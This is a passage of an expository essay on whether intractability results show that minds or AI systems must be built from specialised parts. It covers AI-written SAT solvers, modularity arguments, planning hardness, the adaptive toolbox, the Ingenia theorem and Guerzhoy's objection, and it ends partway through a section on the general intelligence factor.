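The solvers typically scored only about 1 per cent worse on unseen formulas from their own families than on their training formulas. They seldom worked on other families. Only 27 of the 189 attempted formulas from more than half of the other families, and the rest usually stopped quickly without an answer.

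About 81 per cent of the solvers that Green and colleagues examined combined several strategies. Clause learning remained important, and 57.5 per cent of the solvers used it, but only 16.2 per cent used it alone. Each of the four competition winners was the best choice for only 17 to 32 per cent of problem families.

Green and colleagues also state that a general solver assembled from over a hundred of their prototypes won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition, but they list the combination of Satsuma and Kissat as that year's overall winner. These statements can both be true, because SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* describes separate sub-tracks for AI-generated solvers and says these solvers could not win the regular prizes.

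A specialised solver is only worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes to write. In simulations, specialising was the best policy for most families of formulas once there were more than 2,000 formulas to solve, while an existing solver was usually better for small batches. SAT also suits this approach unusually well because a small trusted program can check every answer, without anyone having to trust the AI-written code.

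These results fit the idea of a general learner that produces specialised methods. The same coding agent wrote solvers for all 189 families, and the solvers worked in very different ways. But Green and colleagues found that the solvers combined algorithms from decades of published research instead of introducing new ones.

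## Does intractability show that a mind must be built from specialised parts?

Some psychologists and philosophers argue that the human mind must consist largely of specialised parts, because general-purpose reasoning would take too long. Complexity theory supports part of this argument, since it suggests that no mind can solve every problem quickly and exactly. But specialised parts are only one way to make thinking fast enough, and assembling a good set of them is itself an intractable problem.

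### The argument for modules

Evolutionary psychologists explain the mind as a product of natural selection. Two founders of the field, Cosmides and Tooby (1994), argued in *Origins of domain specificity* that a domain-general system, which has no knowledge or procedures specific to any kind of problem, has to evaluate every alternative it can define. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the complexity of the problem, so an animal that thought this way could not make decisions in time.

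The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, makes a similar argument. By a module he means a part of the mind that has its own function and can work separately from the rest. He expects modules to consult little of the information stored elsewhere. Together, the arguments run as follows:

1. The mind works by computation.
2. It has to make decisions quickly enough for the animal to survive.
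3. General-purpose reasoning, which may draw on anything the animal knows, faces a combinatorial explosion and is too slow.
4. Therefore the mind consists wholly or largely of modules.

Cosmides and Tooby also compare the mind to the body, which has a heart to pump blood and a liver to remove poisons. But a heart does its one job whether a person is hunting, eating or asleep. In the same way, part of a mind could do one job, such as storing memories, for every subject a person thinks about.

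The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a general-purpose system must evaluate every alternative. A formula with 1,000 true/false variables has about 10³⁰¹ possible assignments, yet clause-learning solvers, which use no information about the formula's subject, solve many formulas of this size in seconds without checking every assignment. They fail on some much smaller formulas, such as the pigeonhole formula, so whether general-purpose reasoning is too slow depends on the problem.

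### What the hardness results prove

Two theorems seem to support the claim that general-purpose reasoning is too slow. One is about planning and the other about drawing conclusions from uncertain evidence.

The planning theorem uses STRIPS, a simple language for describing actions. A situation is a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. For example, opening a door might require that the door is unlocked, and afterwards the door is open. The planning problem is to decide whether some sequence of actions leads from the starting situation to the goal.

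Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that this problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class and at least as hard as every problem in NP. Planning may be harder still, because a plan can be too long to write down. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 60 discs, for example, takes 2⁶⁰ − 1 moves, or about 10¹⁸.

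Planning is this hard even when actions are very simple. According to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026), the problem is still PSPACE-complete if each action has at most two preconditions and one postcondition. With one of each, it is NP-hard, but its exact complexity is unknown.

Other restrictions make planning easy. Suppose actions only make facts true, and only require other facts to be true. A planner can then take every available action until nothing new becomes true, and check whether it has reached the goal. Practical planners use this easy problem to help solve the hard one. They estimate how far each situation is from the goal by ignoring anything that actions make false, and explore the most promising situations first. *The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (2012) describes a popular estimate of this kind as an application of Bylander's results.

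This technique works on any problem written in STRIPS, so it is a general method. But according to *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011), Bylander attributed the success of practical planners to analysis and algorithms tailored to each domain.

Gregory Cooper's 1990 theorem about uncertain evidence concerns Bayesian networks, which represent causes and effects as a graph. A medical network might connect smoking to bronchitis and bronchitis to coughing, with a probability for each connection. Cooper proved that calculating the probability of an event in such a network is NP-hard.

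One can build a network that represents a SAT formula. A separate fair coin flip sets each variable to true or false, and a final event occurs if the whole formula is true. With 20 variables there are 2²⁰ equally likely outcomes, so if three of them satisfy the formula, the final event has probability 3/2²⁰. Anyone who could quickly tell whether this probability is above zero could quickly solve SAT. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that even approximating such probabilities is NP-hard.

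Neither theorem favours modules, because both apply to every algorithm. A collection of modules with a rule for choosing among them is also an algorithm. If P and NP differ, it cannot solve every planning problem in polynomial time either, so any mind has to compromise, for example by solving only some instances, accepting worse answers, or sometimes failing.

### Restricting a problem without specialising in a subject

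Parameterised complexity, developed by Rod Downey and Michael Fellows in the 1990s, studies which restrictions make hard problems manageable. It measures running time in terms of both the size of an instance and a second number, called a parameter, that describes the instance's structure.

Vertex cover is the standard example. Suppose a building has 1,000 junctions and 1,000 corridors, and we want to know whether ten guards at junctions can watch every corridor. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten junctions. A computer checking a billion a second would take about 8 million years.

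A better method picks any corridor that nobody is watching. A guard must stand at one end or the other, so the method tries both. In each case it repeats this with another unwatched corridor, until it has placed ten guards. This gives at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, arrangements. Checking each takes about 1,000 steps, so the total is about 10⁶ steps.

With 20 guards the method takes about 10⁹ steps, still only a second or so. With 50 it takes about 10¹⁸, which is more than 30 years. In general, a problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in at most

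f(k) × nᶜ

steps, where n is the size of the instance, k is the parameter, and c is a constant that does not depend on k. For vertex cover, f(k) is 2ᵏ. The function f can grow very quickly, but a large instance is manageable as long as k is small.

The method works equally well if the "corridors" are clashes between exam times or contradictions between witnesses. Its limit is the number of guards, whatever the subject. A mind could therefore reason quickly by tackling only instances with a small parameter, without a separate module for each subject.

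Some parameters, such as tree-width, help with many problems. Tree-width measures roughly how far a graph is from being a tree (a connected graph without cycles). If a Bayesian network has 1,000 yes-or-no variables and a tree-width of 10, a standard algorithm can calculate exact probabilities in a few million steps. In 1990 Bruno Courcelle proved that a single procedure can produce an algorithm for any graph problem written in a certain logical language. For graphs of limited tree-width, the algorithm's running time is proportional to the size of the graph. The language can express vertex cover, three-colouring and the round-trip problem.

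Courcelle's procedure is a mathematical example of a general method that generates specialised ones, since it produces a different algorithm for each problem. It is seldom practical, because the running time can grow extremely fast with the tree-width and the complexity of the problem's description.

Not every natural parameter helps. Planning is probably hard even when a short plan exists. *The Complexity of Planning Revisited* proves that planning is W[2]-complete when the parameter is plan length, which is strong evidence that it is not fixed-parameter tractable. With 1,000 available actions, there are 10¹² possible four-step plans, and each further step multiplies that number by 1,000. No known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

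Parameterised complexity therefore supports the claim that a mind must restrict the problems it tackles, but it does not show that the mind must divide them by subject, a separate claim that the argument for modules combines with the first. It also gives the unified view only limited support, because the guard-placing method relies on a particular feature of vertex cover and cannot be used to plan a journey.

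One of Carruthers's examples illustrates the same distinction. He imagines a simple module for practical reasoning that starts with the animal's strongest desire, such as food. It searches for a belief of the form "if I do this, I will get food" and checks whether the animal can take that action now. If not, it searches for a way to make the action possible, and stops after a fixed number of steps. The module can use beliefs about any subject. Carruthers still counts it as a module because it can do very little with them, but someone who thinks reasoning is general-purpose could accept it just as easily.

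### Specialised knowledge in a general system

*Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* (Samuels, 1998) proposed an alternative, the library model. In this model, perception and language may have their own modules, but a general-purpose mechanism does the reasoning. This mechanism draws on many bodies of specialised knowledge, some of them innate, much as a reader consults different books.

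Ten options at each of twelve steps give a trillion possible sequences. If the reasoner knows enough to rule out all but two options at each step, only 4,096 remain. This reduction is the same whether the knowledge is stored in a module or in a library that a general mechanism uses.

Samuels argued that Cosmides and Tooby had confused two meanings of "domain-general". The term can describe a mechanism that works on many subjects, or one that also has no innate knowledge of any of them. Only a mechanism without such knowledge has to consider every alternative. Cosmides and Tooby's conclusion allows for specialised procedures, specialised representations, or both, and specialised representations alone would fit the library model.

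Samuels also replied to their argument about what an animal can learn. Evolution favours helping a relative when C < r × B, where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. They argued that no individual could learn this rule from experience, because the effects on reproduction take generations to appear. Samuels accepted that such information might have to be innate, but pointed out that a general mechanism could use it.

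PUFF, the lung-disease program with a borrowed reasoning engine, is a working example of this design.

However, a library can be hard to distinguish from a set of modules. Samuels's test is that knowledge can be true or false, whereas a procedure can only work well or badly. But a rule such as "if the patient's lungs empty slowly, suspect asthma" is both a claim about lungs and an instruction for diagnosis. Samuels also found that the available evidence about people with autism and Williams syndrome fitted either model.

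### Deciding what is relevant

A mind made of many specialised parts still has to choose the right part for each problem. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that this problem of choice affected every theory of the mind, and that modules made it worse. He believed that perception and language are modular but that reasoning is not, because almost anything a person knows can turn out to be relevant to a question. He wrote, for example, that botany in principle constrains astronomy.

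Evidence about trees can bear on questions about stars. In 2012 Fusa Miyake and colleagues found a sudden jump in radioactive carbon in Japanese cedar rings from 774 and 775, and many scientists now attribute it to an enormous solar storm. A module for thinking about stars that had access only to facts about stars could not have used this evidence.

Fodor agreed that computation becomes intractable if it has to take account of everything a person believes. But he was sure that human reasoning is sensitive to all of those beliefs, so he concluded that nobody yet knew how the mind computes its thoughts. The argument for modules starts from the same concern about intractability but reaches the opposite conclusion.

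In *Moderately massive modularity*, Carruthers replied that science is a poor model of individual thought. Scientists spend years on a question, work in groups and rely on written records, whereas a person making an everyday decision has only seconds. The tree-ring discovery fits this reply well, because it took a team, laboratory equipment and decades of earlier research.

But everyday thinking also raises the problem of relevance. Sperber's *In Defense of Massive Modularity* gives the example of a person who wakes up and sees a wet street. Normally, they could reasonably conclude that it has rained. But if the council washes the street on the first of each month, and today is the first, that conclusion no longer follows. The person has to recall the washing schedule at the right moment, out of everything else they know.

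Sperber suggests that modules compete for limited mental resources, and that the most salient information usually gets them. The date and the wet street both make the washing schedule more salient, so no central system has to search through every belief. He admits that this is a vague line of research, not a worked-out theory. His proposal also gives the mind a general component, because the same competition determines what is relevant on every subject.

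Carruthers proposes that language combines information from different modules. One module might produce "the toy is in a corner with a long wall on its left" and another "the toy is near the red wall". Grammar can join them into a single sentence, which inner speech then makes available to all the modules.

He supports this with experiments in which someone hides an object in a corner of a rectangular room and then disorients the searcher. Rats and young children search equally often in the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, which has the same shape, even if they could use a distinctive wall to tell the two apart. Adults normally use the distinctive wall, but they search like young children if they have to repeat speech aloud at the same time. Repeating a complex rhythm does not have this effect. This suggests that adults need language to combine shape with colour. But in 2002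 Amy Learmonth, Lynn Nadel and Nora Newcombe weakened the case by finding that young children did use a coloured wall when the room was larger.

Even if Carruthers is right, his theory includes more than specialised parts. He calls it "moderately" massive modularity because the modules share language, which lets a person think about any subject. In the toolbox view's terms, the modules are the tools and language is a large part of the framework.

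### The adaptive toolbox

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues offer a different answer to the problem of limited time. They propose that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics, each of which uses little information and works well in some situations.

One of these heuristics, Take The Best, chooses between two options by checking facts about them in a fixed order. Sweers (2015), in *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*, gives the example of judging which of two cities is larger. If both have a train station, the heuristic might next check whether they have a football team. If only one does, it picks that city and ignores the remaining facts. In computer simulations with real data, Take The Best predicted new cases about as well as, and sometimes better than, multiple regression, a standard statistical method that combines all the facts.

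The heuristic is quick to use, but it works well only if the facts are in a good order. Ten facts have about 3.6 million possible orders, and 20 have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. In 2006 Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon proved that finding the best order is intractable, and so is finding one guaranteed to be close to the best.

A whole toolbox is harder to assemble, because it has several heuristics and a rule for choosing between them. In *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?*, Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues (2015) calculated that an environment with only 10 cues and 50 decisions allows about 10⁷² toolboxes. A computer that had tested a billion toolboxes a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁶.

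A large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard, as vertex cover shows. But in 2018 Otworowska and others published a proof that assembling a good toolbox is NP-hard. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, state a general version of the problem. Let S be the set of situations an animal may face, p(s) the way it perceives situation s, and C(p(s)) the action its mind then chooses. Let m(a, s) be a score from 0 to 1 for how good action a is in situation s. The task is to find a mind C of the permitted kind for which

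(1/|S|) × Σ m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v,

where the sum runs over all situations in S and v is the lowest acceptable average score. If C has to be a toolbox, it must make its decisions quickly and may use only a few of the available cues.

A simplified example shows why this is hard. Suppose an animal should flee in 30 dangerous situations and stay in one safe situation. There are 60 cues, such as a smell or a sound. Each cue occurs in exactly three of the dangerous situations and never in the safe one. The animal can pay attention to only ten cues.

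To behave perfectly, the animal must notice at least one cue in every dangerous situation, since otherwise the danger looks the same as safety. Each cue covers three situations, so ten cues can cover all 30 only if no two overlap. Assembling the perfect toolbox therefore means choosing ten cues that cover each situation exactly once. This is an instance of exact cover by 3-sets, an NP-complete problem that Rich and colleagues also use in their proofs. In this example, there are about 75 billion ways to choose the cues. Once someone has found the right ten, the animal only has to follow the rule "flee if you notice any of these".

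Sweers showed that some restrictions on the environment make it possible to adapt a toolbox efficiently. A simple case is an environment with very few cues and actions. Three yes-or-no cues can distinguish only eight kinds of situation, and if the only actions are fleeing and staying, there are just 2⁸, or 256, possible policies. Testing them all is easy, even if an animal faces millions of situations. But with ten cues there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, which is too many to test. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2021) considers several other plausible assumptions and finds that guaranteeing even minimal rationality remains intractable under them.

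### Does evolution face the same problem?

Supporters of modules and toolboxes usually credit evolution with building them. Cosmides and Tooby argue that natural selection can discover what no individual could learn, because it tests designs on millions of individuals over thousands of generations. Rich and colleagues reply that this only moves the intractable problem from the mind to evolution. They compare four theories:

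| Theory | How the mind chooses an action | Is choosing tractable? | Is adapting the mind tractable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical rationality | Finds the action with the best expected result | No | Yes |
| Resource rationality | Makes the best use of limited computing power | Yes | No |
| Adaptive toolbox | Applies a simple heuristic | Yes | No |
| Massive modularity | Uses many modules, each with limited information | Yes | No |

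Classical rationality is easy to build because one short program, which compares all available actions, works in every environment. But like Levin's universal search, that program may take far too long to finish. The other three theories make decisions quick by assuming that the mind already fits its environment, but that fit is hard to produce.

An obvious objection is that evolution need not guarantee success. Rich and colleagues reply that their results do not assume a perfect or purposeful process. Evolution is a form of randomised search, and on standard assumptions no randomised search can reliably solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

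This answer is correct about reliable success in every possible environment. But evolution only had to succeed in the environments that existed, and it often failed, since most species that ever lived are extinct. Its solutions could also be imperfect. In the example with 30 dangers, suppose some set of ten cues covers them all. Choosing ten cues one at a time, always adding the one that covers the most new dangers, is certain to cover at least 20. Small improvements work here because each cue is useful on its own, but they would not work if cues were useful only in particular combinations, like the numbers on a combination lock.

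Otworowska and colleagues tested the idea in computer simulations, where evolution produced toolboxes that were good enough for survival but did not make consistently good decisions. These preliminary results from artificial environments suggest that evolution can produce a usable toolbox without solving the hard problem. They do not support the stronger claim that people's heuristics are well matched to their surroundings.

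The objection also weakens the original argument for modules, because supporters of modules must hold general reasoning and evolution to the same standard. If evolution can rely on a search that usually works, so can a mind. A general-purpose reasoner would not need to avoid intractable problems if it could sometimes fail or settle for a rough answer.

Rich and colleagues suspect that evolution only partly determined how people choose actions and left them able to configure their own strategies. This would make the mind a general learner of specialised methods. They also suggest that the world must be "friendly" in some way, tending to present problems that minds can solve, but they do not claim to know what makes it so. If the world were not friendly, learning would face the same difficulty as evolution. A later proof uses this kind of reasoning against attempts to build human-like AI.

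## Has learning a human-like mind been proved intractable?

Learning a human-like mind has not so far been proved intractable. The best-known attempt, the Ingenia theorem, proves that no efficient method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce. The researchers who proved it concluded that machine learning cannot produce human-like AI in any realistic amount of time. But human behaviour is only one of the patterns the theorem covers, and a machine might be able to learn it.

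### The Ingenia theorem

Three of the researchers who argued that adapting a mind to its environment is intractable for evolution later made a similar argument about engineers. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by training it on examples of what people do in different situations. The examples contain no errors, and Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, even one not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves as people do must exist. Their theorem is that finding such a program is intractable, even if the program itself runs quickly.

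The formal version of Dr Ingenia's task is called AI-by-Learning. Each situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains the ones a person might show in situation s. Dr Ingenia can sample pairs of situations and behaviours from a probability distribution D. The task is to find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A such that, with probability at least δ(n) over the random choice of examples,

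Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where s is a new situation from D.

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 1,000 possible replies to a remark and a person might give any of ten, a random guess is human-like 1 per cent of the time. The quantities δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If n is 1,000 and the power is 2, both are one in a million. Dr Ingenia then succeeds if one training run in a million produces a program that gives human-like replies 1.0001 per cent of the time.

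According to the theorem, no method can reliably meet even this low standard in polynomial time. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human-like but will be wrong in exponentially many situations.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara, a complexity theorist, showed to be intractable in 2022. Van Rooij and colleagues call it Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example consists of a string x of n bits and a label y, which is 0 or 1. The solver can sample as many examples as it has time for, and knows that one of two cases holds:

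1. Some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x every time.
2. No program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to say which case holds. If n is 10,000 and c is 1/2, the best program in case 2 beats a coin toss by at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The two cases are very different, but they are hard to distinguish because nobody has an efficient way to find the perfect program or to show that none exists.

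Now suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. M would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, as follows:

1. Treat x as a situation and y as the behaviour. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so guessing works half the time. Set the size limit K equal to k.
2. Run M many times. If it succeeds in one run out of 100, then 500 runs will all fail less than 1 per cent of the time.
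3. Test each program that M produces on new examples. If a successful program is right 51 per cent of the time, it will get about 510,000 out of a million right, while a program that guesses will get within a few thousand of 500,000.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer "case 1". Otherwise answer "case 2".

In case 2 no program of the permitted size can do noticeably better than guessing, so M cannot cause a wrong answer. The whole procedure takes polynomial time, but most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method, even one that makes random choices, can solve an NP-hard problem. If they are right, M cannot exist.

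### Guerzhoy's objection

This argument works only if M can learn from the examples in Hirahara's problem, which have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues use D for the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce AI-by-Learning, but let D be any distribution that a program can sample in polynomial time in their proof.

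The blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains that a distribution is sampleable if some algorithm can turn random bits into text that follows it. Such distributions include many that human behaviour would never produce. For example, a record of human chess games has to follow the rules, but a program could just as easily sample illegal moves.

Each meaning of D causes a problem. If D is human behaviour, the proof fails at its first step, because M might learn well from human examples and be useless on Hirahara's. If D can be any sampleable distribution, the proof works, but AI-by-Learning is then the problem of learning any efficiently computable pattern. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no efficient method is likely to do that.

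Guerzhoy makes the same point using ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Nothing in the proof depends on the examples being human behaviour, so one could replace each mention of human behaviour with "labelling ImageNet photographs" and conclude that no machine can learn to label them. But in 2012 a neural network learned to do this well, with the right label among its top five guesses about 85 per cent of the time. One could also conclude that no machine can learn the very easy task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

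The mistake resembles arguing that a formula with only two entries in each clause must be hard because SAT is NP-complete.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty of building human-like AI, because real engineers have worse data than their hypothetical engineer, Dr Ingenia. But as Guerzhoy notes, they made the task easier in some ways and may have made it harder in another, by requiring the method to work on every sampleable distribution when a real engineer needs it to work on only one.

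The theorem's low standard also makes it hard to apply to human writing. A random guess at the next word of a passage, from a vocabulary of 50,000, would match the writer's word 0.002 per cent of the time, but even small language models often choose the right word. These situations are not small, since a passage of 1,000 words takes up about 16,000 bits. No finite test can refute a theorem about what happens as n grows, but if human writing were as hard to learn as the examples in Hirahara's problem, we would not expect language models to predict it at all.

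Van Rooij and colleagues reply to such examples in advance by citing studies in which AI systems seemed human-like until researchers tested them more strictly. These studies are good evidence that the systems differ from people, but a system can fail a strict test of human-likeness and still do better than chance.

### Could the proof be repaired?

One obstacle Guerzhoy describes is that a mathematical proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested it is significant that the proof covers only distributions that a program can sample in polynomial time. But that restriction still admits countless distributions unlike anything people do. For the proof to apply to human behaviour, someone would have to show that human behaviour is nearly as varied as this whole class of distributions.

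Another approach would be to find some human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, so perhaps some of what they do is as unpredictable as the output of a good cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that this would work, because people have limited working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. The calculation may be easy to learn from examples that include the written steps, and leaving those steps out makes the task artificial. No learner can predict messages that someone has encrypted with a secret random key used only once, but we learn little about the human mind from this.

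A human-like AI would not need to predict such messages anyway. Fortnow argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that learning systems handle complicated data by modelling it with a probability distribution. The process that produced the data may be too complex for them to reproduce, but the distribution is simpler, and a computer can calculate its probabilities. For example, a model could learn to write the ordinary parts of an email and treat an encrypted attachment as random characters, which is the best a person without the key could do.

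A repaired proof would also have to rule out every inductive bias that might suit human behaviour. Image-recognition networks learned to label photographs partly because their design suits natural images, and another design might suit human behaviour equally well.

Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. He does not claim that their proof cannot be repaired, or that a machine can learn to behave like a human. His objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest were still defending the theorem's conclusion that year.

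Guerzhoy's later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), adds an argument from human origins. If physical processes on Earth produced people, and producing anything with human-level language is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or humans are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. This argument is weaker than his original objection because evolution had to produce only one talking species and had billions of years to do so. It didn't have to solve ever larger instances of a problem or copy anyone's behaviour from examples.

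### Training a network with three nodes

Similar results about neural networks are much older. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network with only three nodes is NP-complete. Two of the nodes receive the inputs. Each multiplies every input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total is above an adjustable threshold. In the simplest version, the third node switches on only if both of the others are on. The problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds give the right output for every training example.

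The proof is a reduction from a puzzle about dividing a set in two. Suppose a school wants to split its pupils into two classes, and has a list of groups of friends. No group may end up entirely in one class. This is easy if every group is a pair, but NP-complete if groups can have three members. To turn the puzzle into a training problem, give the network one input per pupil and use these examples:

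- When every input is 0, the output should be on.
- When one pupil's input is 1 and the rest are 0, the output should be off. There is one such example for each pupil.
- When the inputs for one group are 1 and the rest are 0, the output should be on. There is one such example for each group.

Suppose some weights fit all the examples. Each pupil's own example must then switch off at least one of the first two nodes. Pupils whose examples switch off the first node go in class 1, and the rest go in class 2. If a whole group landed in class 1, each member's weight at the first node would be negative enough to switch that node off alone, so the members together would also switch it off. The network's output for the group would then be off when it should be on. Weights that fit the examples therefore always give a permitted division, and any permitted division gives weights that fit.

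Engineers nevertheless train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. They can do this partly because they do not need a perfect fit, and partly because photographs and text, unlike these training examples, do not encode a hard puzzle.

Making a network larger also makes it easier to train. A network with one node for each training example can fit any set of yes-or-no examples that don't contradict each other, because each node can respond to a single example. Its weights can be chosen without any search, but it only memorises the examples. In 2014 Roi Livni, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ohad Shamir found a less extreme benefit when they used a small network to generate data. Larger networks learned the data more easily than a network of the original size did.

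The Ingenia theorem also depends on the size limit. If M could return programs much longer than k bits, one of them might beat guessing even in case 2, and the procedure would then give the wrong answer. Hirahara's proof allows the learner a limited amount of extra length. Removing the limit would still not make every pattern learnable, because no efficient learner could learn a secure cipher.

### One way of learning or several

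Like the hardness results for planning, the Ingenia theorem applies equally to a single method and to a collection of methods. If P and NP differ in the strong sense that the proof requires, neither kind of learner can efficiently learn every efficiently computable pattern. Supporters of the unified view and the toolbox view must therefore both limit their claims to patterns that matter in practice.

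Van Rooij and colleagues argue that engineers could not avoid the theorem by building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could efficiently build and join the parts, they could efficiently build the whole, which the theorem rules out. This reasoning is valid, but it relies on the theorem applying to human behaviour. Even if the theorem did apply, it would show only that engineers cannot copy a human mind from examples of behaviour, whether that mind uses one method or many. It would not cover a system that learned mathematics by having a program check its proofs, because such a system does not need to imitate anyone.

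Some patterns do favour a learner with several methods. Suppose each example is a random string of 100 bits, and its label is 1 if a secret selection of about 50 of those bits contains an odd number of 1s. Neural networks normally learn through many small changes to their weights, each slightly reducing their errors. That approach fails here because a selection with even one bit wrong predicts the labels no better than a coin toss, so small changes give no sign of progress. Gaussian elimination treats each example as an odd-or-even equation and finds the secret selection from about 110 examples. But if a small percentage of the labels are wrong, elimination fails too, and nobody has published an efficient method that works.

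## Is human intelligence one ability or many?

The hardness theorems don't settle whether people think with one method or many. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but either a single general ability or a collection of separate abilities can produce this pattern. The effects of brain damage are more informative. They suggest that the brain has specialised parts for tasks such as recognising faces and understanding language, and also a shared network for many kinds of difficult problem.

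### What the general factor measures

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern across nearly every kind of mental test. They measure such links by correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that when 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, all 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. According to *g versus c*, though, tables of correlations from intelligence tests often contain a few values that are zero or negative.

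Spearman proposed that a general factor, which he called g, contributes to every test. Factor analysis, the technique he invented to measure it, starts from a table of correlations. Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, gives an example with six tests, of which these are four:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | – | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
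| Test 2 | 0.72 | – | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test 3 | 0.63 | 0.56 | – | 0.42 |
| Test 4 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – |

Factor analysis assigns each test a number, called its loading, chosen so that multiplying the loadings of two tests gives their correlation. Here the loadings 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 work exactly (for example, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). The other two tests have loadings of 0.5 and 0.4. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in its scores (the differences between people) that g accounts for. That share is 81 per cent for test 1, 16 per cent for test 6 and 45 per cent on average.

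Real tests give similar figures. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, put the usual share at 40 to 60 per cent. *Multifactorial structure of cognitive assessment tests in the UK Biobank* reports a lower share, 32 per cent, for nine tests from a large British health study.

Because g only describes differences between people, an all-purpose reasoning mechanism that was identical in everyone would contribute nothing to it. Conversely, poor childhood nutrition could slightly weaken many separate abilities and produce a general factor without any all-purpose mechanism. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) suggests that g may be like an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing but does not cause their success.

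### Correlations without a general ability

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson spent decades arguing that Spearman's evidence did not establish a general ability. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) used dice to imitate ten tests taken by 36 boys. For each boy, he and his students threw 145 dice, each standing for a separate mental factor, and added up the dice that belonged to each test. Of the 145, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 counted towards two to five. None counted towards all ten, so none could represent a general ability. The scores still passed the statistical check that Spearman used to detect one.

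Thomson had chosen the overlaps between the tests deliberately. His later sampling model leaves them to chance. Suppose a mind has N independent elements, and people differ equally in each. One test draws on a random fraction p of the elements and another on a random fraction q, and a person's score is the sum of the elements used. The tests use pN and qN elements and share about pqN, so their correlation is about

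pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq).

With 1,000 elements, p = 0.36 and q = 0.49, the tests use 360 and 490 elements and share about 176. Their correlation is √(0.36 × 0.49) = 0.42, even though the model contains no general ability. In the table above, a general factor with loadings of 0.6 and 0.7 gives the same correlation. *Measuring mental capacity* calls the two models "statistically indistinguishable", although they describe the brain very differently.

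Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that an element able to help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so the model has only cut g into pieces. This criticism is fair for the random version but applies less well to the dice, none of which contributed to more than half of the tests. Tredoux also complains that the sampling model does not explain how a mind divides a task among its elements or combines their results. The toolbox view has to explain this too.

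### Abilities that help each other grow

Test scores could also be correlated because abilities help each other develop. For instance, a child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more words. In 2006, van der Maas and others turned this idea into the mutualism model, with equations that ecologists use for species that benefit each other.

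Let xᵢ be a child's level in ability i, Kᵢ the level that ability would reach without help, aᵢ its rate of growth, and Mᵢⱼ the strength with which ability j helps it. Then

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. The first part describes growth that slows down as the ability approaches its limit, and the second adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

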